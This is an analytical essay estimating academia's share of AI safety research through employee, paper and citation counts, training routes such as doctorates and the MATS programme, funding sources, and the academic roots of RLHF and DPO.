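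Counting authors instead of employees gives a much bigger field. In a keyword study covering both safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored 9,634 of these authors as having written only about safety, but just 1,233 of those had written more than one of the papers. Most presumably worked on safety only briefly, and the keywords were broad. Still, a list of 70 organisations is bound to miss most people like this, and the conferences where they publish have many academic authors.

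### The worked example with 600 specialists

In the worked example, the academics led the specialists 216 direct workers to 100. With 600 specialists and no other change, the specialists lead 600 to 216. The two groups would be equal if the number of academics were discounted by about 44 percent instead of 80.

Like Hilton's figure of 300, the academic figure needs updating. The organisations on McAleese's list that existed by 2020 account for 154 FTEs at the sizes he gives them. Using his method for both years, the specialists start at 154, compared with 216 for the academics, and roughly quadruple in five years. The academic contribution would have to grow 2.8-fold over the same period to match them.

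It may well have done so. Suppose that the number of academics in AI doubled to 180,000 and that the share of their research on short-term safety doubled from 3 to 6 percent, with everything else as before:

relevant share = (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.06 × 0.10) = 0.009 + 0.006 = 0.015

That makes 2,700 academics with relevant work, equivalent to 540 direct workers, so the two sides are nearly level. The academic estimate may still be too low. McAleese found that technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year, and one of his readers compared this with growth of perhaps 30 to 40 percent a year among capabilities researchers. The capabilities figure isn't specific to universities, but if the academic side had grown by 30 percent a year for five years, its 216 would have become about 800.

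The result depends as much on the grouping as on the growth. The 600 specialists include 131 who work at universities. Sorting everyone by employer moves those 131 to the academic side, so a 600 to 540 lead for the specialists becomes a 671 to 469 lead for universities. Without any update to the academic figure, companies, nonprofits and others would still lead by 469 to 347.

The new headcount reverses the original result, but a modest update to the other half of the calculation can reverse it again. The example needs evidence of how much safety research academics now do, and counting papers is a better way to measure that than counting people.

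### Safety papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) provides the most useful count for this purpose. It classifies all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability (including methods for explaining a model's outputs), or general capabilities. The safety class is narrow, covering frontier models and misalignment, and contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total.

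| Conference year | Safety share | On safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the growth came after 2023. Interpretability, the study of what trained models compute, is the largest topic with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Some topics that specialists consider important hardly appear.

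Silva and Oduro found almost the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three devoted to ethics. Safety rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The two studies used nearly identical classes and language models from the same developer, DeepSeek, so they would tend to share any mistake about what counts as safety. That weakens the confirmation, but the second result still makes it unlikely that the rise is peculiar to three conferences.

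Silva and Oduro also checked their model's labels against those of a model from a different family. For 98 percent of papers, the two models agreed on whether the paper belonged in either the safety or the ethics class. They agreed less often on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper or only a side note. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements on this point and sided with the study's own label in 29 of 34 cases. Errors of this size could account for a difference of a few dozen papers, but not for the sharp growth.

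### Who wrote them?

The conference study searched the full texts of papers for tracked organisations (safety groups, training programmes and funders), and a language model checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. The study did not sort papers into academic and non-academic. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers with an available text, about 600 had a link to a tracked organisation. The count was 5 out of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 out of 954 in 2026.

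The 56 percent figure is based on only nine papers, too few for a reliable percentage, so it is safer to compare 2026 with the earlier years combined. Before 2026, about 450 of some 1,350 papers had a link, or one in three, so the share has roughly halved to 16 percent. The study estimates that it missed around 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to 17 or 18 percent. The tracked organisations are publishing more every year, but the output of people with no visible connection to them is growing much faster.

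The other 804 papers from 2026 do not exactly match the academic contribution, because the tracked list was never meant to separate universities from everyone else. It combines companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with training programmes such as MATS and SPAR, funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and at least one academic institute, Mila in Montreal. A paper by an engineer at a chip maker, or by an independent researcher with no grant from these funders, has no link to the list but is not academic. A paper by a Mila professor, or by a Berkeley student who thanks Open Philanthropy, is academic but does have a link. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, and the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder in 10.

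Training programmes also make it harder to separate academic papers from the rest. The study credits a paper to MATS, one such programme, if its authors thank MATS for a fellowship, even if they list a university as their affiliation.

The ranking of organisations depends on a similar choice. The study names one leading organisation for each linked paper, the one that it presumes led the work, and it also counts every paper on which an organisation appears:

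| By leading organisation | Papers | By any affiliation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | Google DeepMind | 107 |
| Mila | 46 | OpenAI | 74 |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | Anthropic | 51 |

DeepMind leads 42 papers but appears on 107, largely because its researchers co-author and mentor work that other people lead. A company was counted as the leader only if its own staff led the paper. The rule for non-corporate groups was looser, so Mila was credited with some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored. According to the study, the company figures would increase significantly under the same rule, so a difference of four or six papers at the top of the first ranking means very little.

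Even so, a rough estimate suggests that universities probably lead most of the narrow safety papers at these conferences. If a third of the 804 unlinked papers came from companies, nonprofits or independents, the other 536 would be academic. That is 56 percent of the year's 954 papers, before adding any from Mila or from professors with safety grants. A third is probably too high, since the best-known safety groups of this kind are on the list. For universities to lead less than half of the papers, organisations missing from the list would have to have produced a surprisingly large number.

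Leech was estimating how much academics help by accident while working on something else, but many of the academics behind these papers work directly on alignment or on attacks against language models. His 80 percent discount for having other aims may be too harsh for them, though it is unclear by how much. The study scored how central safety was to each paper but not how relevant the paper was to existential risk, because language models were poor at judging relevance and people sometimes disagreed with each other. According to the study, its total may include papers on narrow topics with only a vague connection to realistic dangers.

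The choice of conferences probably favours universities, because academics need conference papers for their careers, whereas much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. By its own description, the study covers how safety is becoming part of machine learning, not the whole safety field. Companies also publish on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts only in 2023. Not all of these are about safety, but many of those that are would not appear in conference proceedings.

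Starting from a list of organisations creates the opposite problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* expanded its collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs, including Google Research and Meta but only a few university groups. A collection like this will contain little work by professors who aren't on such lists, though the dispute is about how much they contribute.

### What the narrow count leaves out

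A narrow safety category excludes a great deal of university research. Silva and Oduro's version, which is close to the one in the conference study, includes research on how models represent things in general, attacks that extract private data from a language model, and work on making language models resist malicious inputs. They classify explanations written for the people affected by a decision as ethics, along with methods for training a model without exposing private data. Social bias in language models normally goes into ethics too, even if the model is very capable. Making a narrow image classifier resist malicious inputs counts as reliability.

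These boundaries are sensible if the aim is to count work on extreme risks, but they exclude most of what other researchers call safety. When Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's, they found 1,882 papers that the earlier study had classed as safety. Under the narrower rules, only 27 percent of these were safety, while 31 percent were reliability, 10 percent were ethics, and 32 percent were general machine learning. Many of the general machine learning papers used safety terms in another sense, such as "conservative" for learning methods that keep a system close to actions it has already seen.

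If AI safety is defined broadly, the omitted ethics papers alone outnumber the safety papers. Silva and Oduro confirmed 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety between 2020 and 2025, although safety led in the final year by 1,282 to 1,213. Companies seem to be leaving ethics to universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and concluded that only academics now research ethics and bias in generative AI. That is slightly too strong, since companies have not stopped completely, but it fits the idea that a broad definition raises the universities' share.

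The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, used an even broader definition. It trained a model to recognise anything commonly associated with AI safety or security and applied it to a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 relevant articles from 2017 to 2022. Some of the prominent clusters were on fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from.

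A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. That is about nineteen times the number of safety papers in the conference study, which covers more years but far fewer publications and a much narrower subject. Safety's share of AI research was about 2 percent in both editions because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly. ETO treats all these numbers as estimates because its model sometimes accepts irrelevant articles. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so its count probably understates the contribution of Chinese universities.

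Universities hold most of the top places in ETO's rankings. In the first edition, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers, and Google led among the most highly cited tenth of each year's articles. In the update, Google was the biggest producer, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon led the highly cited group. The order can change this much in one year, so it would be unwise to read much into who comes first. The stable pattern seems to be that one company can match the largest universities, and many other universities rank below them.

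### Counting citations as well as papers

Counting papers gives minor and major results equal weight. To try to correct for this, Strauss and colleagues compared citations to papers from companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to identify 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, defined broadly to include bias, privacy and policy.

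The universities had 795 of the papers and the companies had 383. Many papers have authors from several places, so the study also divided the credit among institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. Counted this way, the universities had 438 papers, or 63 percent of the total, and the companies had 255. The companies devoted a slightly larger share of their generative AI research to safety and reliability, 16 percent compared with 12 percent for the universities.

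Those figures understate academia's lead in volume, because the five companies include most of the leading American developers, while the six universities are a small sample of the institutions that do AI research. The study also leaves out nonprofits and government institutes, so it can't show how universities compare with the rest of the field.

Company papers, however, are cited more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI papers, with credit divided, the average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper 22. Part of the gap arises because companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models, subjects that attract many citations. But after allowing for subject, the odds of being among the most cited 1 percent were still about four and a half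 times higher for company papers.

This is evidence that company research has had more influence per paper, and anyone who relies on the number of academic papers has to account for it. It is less clear that the companies' work is better. A company's paper may describe a model that thousands of other researchers use, and they will cite it even if they learned nothing from its safety methods. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations and are more insular. If that holds for safety research, some of the companies' advantage comes from money and from well-funded researchers citing one another.

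The data also has gaps, some of which lower the count of the companies' research. The main database contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added research from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta. They also counted research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, but had no similar source for professors' blogs.

The largest known gap in the dataset is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022), on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. It had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset contained only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, which was 17,709, by almost three quarters. Strauss and colleagues caution that citations don't account for originality, and that in many areas academics establish the basic concepts before companies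 refine and apply them. For example, a citation to InstructGPT counts for OpenAI even if some of the ideas behind it came from a university.

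## Who trains AI safety researchers?

When someone earns a doctorate at Berkeley and then joins Anthropic, the safety papers they write there are counted as Anthropic's, even though Berkeley taught them how to do research. Almost everyone who works in AI safety studied at a university. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicts that most newcomers will come from academia too, because most research happens there. If universities supply the people for the whole field, counts of papers and employees understate what universities contribute. How much credit universities deserve depends on what they taught these people and on what would have happened without that teaching.

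### A doctorate or a fellowship

The two main routes into safety research are doctoral study and mentored fellowships. A doctoral student does research under a professor, typically for four years in the UK and five or six in the US. A fellow works with an established safety researcher for a few months. The largest fellowship programme is MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort was its biggest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year instead of two.

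The main MATS programme lasts ten to twelve weeks. About 75 percent of fellows then continue for another six months, or sometimes a year, according to MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. A typical fellow therefore trains for closer to nine months than three.

| | Doctorate | MATS |
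|---|---|---|
| Length | Four to six years | 10 to 12 weeks, usually with a long extension |
| Supervisor | Usually a professor | Usually a researcher at a company, nonprofit or government institute |
| Stipend | $40,000 a year on a Future of Life Institute fellowship | $15,000 for summer 2026 |
| What the trainee leaves with | A degree and a dissertation | A mentor's reference and often a paper |

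University departments choose their own doctoral students, so there is no single admission rate to compare with MATS's. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, 804 reached mentor review, 189 were on at least one mentor's ranked list, and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers. Language models did much of the early sorting by scoring applications against written criteria.

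A place at MATS costs far less than a doctorate. In an appeal for donations for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The stipend for a five-year doctorate under the Future of Life Institute's scheme is $200,000 before tuition, enough to pay for almost five MATS places. Per week, however, the doctorate is much cheaper. It costs about $770 before tuition, compared with $3,400 for a twelve-week fellowship. The student also produces research for most of the five years.

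The figure of $40,800 is probably too low by now. For winter 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, a total of $43,200, although Kidd said that most fellows spend much less on computing than they could. The average cost per fellow is also higher than the cost of adding one more. The cash donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* for 2025 total about $20.9 million, and the programme was supporting roughly 200 fellows a year at the time. That is about $100,000 per fellow, though some of the money was presumably for later cohorts.

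MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier figure, for pre-2025 alumni, was 80 percent. Kidd's count includes independent researchers living on grants as well as people with jobs. These are the programme's own numbers, but even a somewhat lower share would be impressive. Comparing the MATS share with the share of all computing doctorates who enter safety would be unfair, because people apply to MATS in order to work in safety and most doctoral students never intended to.

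### Learning research and learning safety

A safety researcher has to learn how to do research, which includes designing experiments, finding mistakes in results and writing papers. They also have to learn ideas specific to safety, such as why a model might behave well during training in order to hide a different goal. A doctorate in physics, for example, teaches plenty of research skills but little about AI safety.

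MATS depends heavily on applicants already having general research skills. In summer 2026, it scored applicants to its empirical track 50 percent on research skills, 35 percent on technical ability and 15 percent on soft skills. MATS reduced the research score if an applicant's experience was in another area, but even experience in a distant field kept 60 percent of its value, whereas Leech discounted academic work in neighbouring fields by 80 percent. The two discounts aren't strictly comparable, since MATS was judging what people might do next and Leech was judging the research they already do, but MATS evidently thinks general research training transfers fairly well.

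Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows with research experience do much better on average than those without, and that many people would do well to stay in academia and finish a doctorate. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 28 percent of applicants to the ninth cohort were at doctoral level, 36 percent at master's level and 35 percent at bachelor's level, while 2 percent had no college education.

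But people do not seem to get into MATS because of a doctorate. Kidd said that about 15 percent of fellows have one and 20 percent haven't yet finished a bachelor's degree. For earlier cohorts, MATS put the share with a doctorate at 13 percent in summer 2023 and 10 percent the following winter. If anything, doctorates are less common among fellows than among applicants, although the applicant figures may include people who were still working on theirs. This suggests that universities matter to MATS mainly because they give students their first experience of research, which they can get well before a doctorate.

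How much doctoral students learn about safety depends on their supervisor. At CHAI, or in David Krueger's group, a student can learn both how to do research and about safety from the same person. Elsewhere, the professor may be learning the subject along with the student. In a 2024 paper cited by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some academics in language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify which parts of a model produce a behaviour. In 2023, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam wrote that one faculty member there wanted to design a course that included some alignment, and that four others were at least starting to read about existential risk.

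A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* expected graduate students to get better mentoring on average than people in nonprofits or working alone, but to spend most of their time on irrelevant problems. As a remedy, the post suggested that safety researchers define smaller and clearer problems, so that professors who know how to supervise could take on students without first becoming experts in alignment. Critics doubted that anyone could simplify the hardest problems this way without losing what makes them hard. A commenter on the other post couldn't imagine how a student could publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity.

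Universities therefore deserve much of the credit for general research training, but much less for training in safety. MATS fellows get most of their safety training from mentors at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood and UK AISI. MATS also provides benefits other than training. Of the 123 alumni who chose to answer its 2025 survey, 32 said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, while 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A better résumé may help one person get a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken, so it benefits the alumnus more than the field. The same is true of the prestige of a doctorate from a famous university.

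### Where new doctorates go

Universities are producing a record number of computing doctorates. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, North American departments that reported in both years awarded 2,048 doctorates, up 14.4 percent. But they admitted 2,982 new doctoral students, down 12.8 percent, so the number of graduates will probably drop in a few years. Industry is still the most common destination, taking more than 60 percent of new US doctorates whose employment is known, according to the Computing Research Association. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives the Taulbee Survey's average response rate as 73 percent.

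The long shift of AI PhD graduates towards companies, however, seems to have paused. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of new AI doctorates in the US and Canada rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024. It states both that industry's share stayed flat and that all of the growth went to academia. Those statements conflict, because if academia took all the growth, industry's share must have fallen. Perhaps the number going into industry stayed flat, rather than its share.

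The safety field needs only a small part of this supply. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety staff in 2025, growing by 21 percent a year, or roughly 125 people. That is 6 percent of the computing doctorates awarded in North America in one year. MATS alone, with three cohorts of about 120, now trains almost three times as many people a year as the field added by this count. McAleese probably missed many people, but even if the true growth were twice as large, it would be hard to argue that the field lacks newcomers.

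According to Kidd, the field lacks people who can soon lead a project or a team. Hiring managers told him they had the money but applicants were not good enough to justify the extra work of managing them. One person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 people reporting to them. A doctorate might help because it gives students years to develop their own judgement about which problems to work on. Kidd thought most of the prominent people who start new lines of safety research had spent a long time in doctoral programmes, and gave Alex Turner as an example. But he also named Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who have no doctorate and spent years at MIRI, so the long apprenticeship may matter more than the university.

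Universities also have to retain the people who supervise doctoral students. Transformer estimates that the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Boaz Barak has taken a position at OpenAI and Roger Grosse at Anthropic, and both have kept their university posts. A professor who does this has less time for doctoral students but may bring them better problems to work on. Company researchers also mentor MATS fellows, who may later work at a university.

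### Would they have entered anyway?

A programme's contribution depends on what its students would have done without it. MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done that summer instead, and let them choose several answers. Half said independent research, 46 percent said studying on their own, and 41 percent said working at a technology company. In the next winter cohort, MATS found that 24 percent might have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent with one. So a large minority would probably have stayed close to the field.

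Kidd argues that this makes the alternative sound better than it is. Without MATS, in his view, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. In that case, MATS mostly helps people start sooner and do better work, and the field would have lost only some of its alumni without it. If half of the 75 percent who now work in safety would have done so without MATS, Kidd's figure of $40,800 per place implies a cost of about $109,000 per additional researcher.

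It also matters whether we imagine losing one place at MATS or the whole programme. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list, so if one fellow had dropped out, someone nearly as good could have taken the place. Without MATS, however, all 126 people with offers would have needed another route.

The same distinction applies to universities, where it makes a bigger difference. If Berkeley had no computer science department, most of its students would have studied somewhere else. If there were no universities at all, there would be almost no safety researchers, but also almost no one to build the AI systems they worry about. Anyone who credits universities with all the good their graduates do for safety should also hold them responsible for the graduates who make AI more powerful. The same problem applies to MATS on a much smaller scale. In 2024, MATS listed three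 alumni who had described their work as capabilities work. Two of them were at Anthropic doing pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

Even when the training clearly mattered, a university and a mentored programme can both claim credit for the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would produce 1 unit of safety work a year with neither kind of training, 3 with only a doctorate, 2 with only a fellowship and 8 with both. Together, the doctorate and the fellowship add 7 units. The university can claim 6 of them, because the researcher would have produced only 2 units with the fellowship alone. The fellowship programme can claim 5, because the researcher would have produced only 3 with the doctorate alone. These claims total 11 units, which is 4 more than the training added.

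One way to divide the 7 units between the university and the fellowship is to use what economists call the Shapley value, which averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The university adds 2 units if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so it gets 4. The fellowship adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so it gets 3. Arguing that universities supply the whole field usually means crediting them with all 7 units, or even all 8.

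### Who pays for the training?

The same philanthropy supports much of both routes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it, gave about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash that MATS received in 2025, or 96 percent. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, reported that since January 2024 Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million to nonprofits, universities, individual researchers and others working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving followed its first grant to CHAI, at Berkeley, with about $11 million over five years in 2021. Comparisons between universities and nonprofits therefore partly reflect how one funder divides its budget.

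Governments mostly pay for general research training. In 2022, UK Research and Innovation, the main British funding agency, offered £117 million for centres to train doctoral students in AI. Trustworthy AI was one of its priorities, alongside subjects such as health, agriculture and defence. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, so most safety organisations turn to private donors. Agencies have been more willing to fund broader safety research. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* pointed to the US military's Assured Autonomy programme and argued that the safety community had overlooked a long history of such work.

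Some public programmes also contain private money. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropy that funds safety work. A professor with one of these grants would appear to have entirely public funding.

When a philanthropy funds a professor's safety research, whether academia or the philanthropy deserves the credit depends on what the grant changed. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* suspected that if a donor endows a chair in AGI safety, the university will take the money, support what its professors were going to do anyway and add "AGI safety" to the press release. If the donor instead funds a particular project under a particular professor, the commenter noted, it can compare the project with others outside academia. The endowed chair may therefore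 add little to safety. With the project grant, the donor can take credit for choosing the problem, and the university for providing a professor and students able to work on it.

A philanthropy deserves less credit for a project that another funder would have paid for. One reader suggested that academics who work on alignment should try ordinary research funders first, leaving more philanthropic money for independent researchers, who have fewer places to apply. Some academics may already work without money from safety philanthropies. In the 2026 conference data, about five in six safety papers had no visible link to any of the tracked organisations, which include the main safety philanthropies. Some of those papers came from companies, and some authors may not have named their funders, but safety philanthropy probably didn't pay for most of the rest.

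## Who deserves credit for training AI on human feedback?

Companies take ideas as well as graduates from universities. A well-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human judgements, predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the papers that made RLHF practical, but they drew on decades of university work. In 2023, a group at Stanford found a simpler way to get much the same result.

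### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text, most of it from the internet. Given a question about the capital of France, such a model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To get answers instead, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 further in three steps, with feedback from 40 contractors the company hired. They called the result InstructGPT and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

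1. For about 13,000 prompts, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written.
2. For 33,000 prompts, people ranked several of the model's answers. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

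The second step needs a formula that connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73 percent. A difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the difference stays the same.

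For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

The third step can go wrong because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and is least reliable on answers unlike those people compared. Developers therefore subtract a second penalty, which grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those it had after the first step. A setting called β controls the size of this penalty. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how much it can change to increase its reward.

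### The ideas from universities

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, then both statisticians at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, published the preference formula in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them in pairs. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. Chess ratings use a similar idea, predicting who will win from the difference between two players' scores.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell at Berkeley published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from someone's behaviour. RLHF also learns its reward from people, but it uses their judgements, so it can teach things nobody can demonstrate. Lambert describes the two problems as closely related but the methods as entirely different, so RLHF probably owes less to inverse reinforcement learning than their shared aim suggests.

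TAMER, which Brad Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced in 2009, is closer to RLHF. A person watches a system act and scores what it does. The system learns to predict the scores and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. RLHF also learns a model of human feedback, but usually from comparisons instead of scores. Another difference is that TAMER chooses each action without planning ahead.

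*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* includes TAMER and inverse reinforcement learning in its list of academic ideas, but leaves out two groups whose work is even closer to RLHF. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, of the University of Paris-Sud and the French research institute Inria, had people compare a system's attempts at a task and used the comparisons to learn a reward. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, had their system ask which of two short stretches of behaviour was better, though they tested it with simulated answers.

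### The 2017 paper

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined these ideas with deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Of the six authors, two worked at OpenAI, three worked at DeepMind, and Tom Brown listed no employer. They wrote that their algorithm takes "the same basic approach" as Akrour's later papers and that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. They also cited TAMER, Ng and Russell, and Bradley and Terry.

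In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the system practised earning the reward the model predicted. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

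Earlier groups had worked on much simpler problems. Akrour's team, for example, used small tasks and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues say their main contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which seems fair. They took the basic method from universities and showed that it could work on problems where nobody had managed to use it before.

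To decide which clips to show people, they adapted an idea from a 2014 paper on active reward learning, also on Leech's list, by Christian Daniel and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random, so a citation doesn't show how much an idea helped.

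### From games to language

OpenAI first applied the method to language models in 2019, and then to summarising text in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues say InstructGPT follows these two projects. But they also cite earlier attempts to use human feedback on language, including a 2018 paper by Carolin Lawrence and Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University on interpreting questions. So academics were already applying human feedback to language, though with far smaller models.

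The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same-sized GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3 when it had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Few universities could match OpenAI's advantages, which included GPT-3 and prompts from its customers. By the time the paper came out, two of its authors had left OpenAI. Amanda Askell had gone to Anthropic and Christiano to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

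### What direct preference optimisation removes

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train on comparisons without reinforcement learning. All six authors were at Stanford, and one also worked at CZ Biohub, a nonprofit research institute. The method, known as DPO, has the same goal as the third step of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model.

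Earlier researchers had already worked out what the ideal model for this goal would look like. If x is a prompt, y an answer, π_ref the starting model and r the reward, the ideal model π gives each answer this probability:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model keeps the starting model's probabilities but shifts them towards answers with higher rewards. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the equation can also give the reward in terms of the two models:

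r(x,y) = β × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x)

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term containing Z(x) is the same for each and cancels out. The difference then depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. DPO adjusts the language model directly until these changes predict people's choices.

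Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made answer A four times as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The difference in rewards is 0.5 × ln(4 / 0.5), about 1.04, which means a 74 percent chance that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, training makes A still more likely relative to B, and the adjustment is bigger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

DPO therefore removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning, and the need to generate new answers during training. It still needs human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that an organisation using RLHF has to validate its reward model separately and track every update to it, whereas one using DPO has no such model to check.

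In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and was at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue. But according to Lambert, no clearly influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers found it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. Two of the first successes were Zephyr-Beta, from the company Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, who worked on both, writes that one of the Stanford authors thanked him for "saving DPO".

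### What developers use now

The developers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their full training methods, so the best evidence on current practice comes from companies and nonprofits that release more detail. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes training with many more stages than InstructGPT had. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, for example, learned from about a million example answers and then about a million preference pairs. Its last stage was reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so it needed no model of human judgement.

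Learning from checkable answers has since become much more important. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it for most of the reinforcement learning behind its R1 model and added preference-based reward models near the end. According to *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training when they train models for checkable reasoning or to act as agents. More recently, companies such as Xiaomi and Nvidia have trained separate specialist models and then taught a single model to match them.

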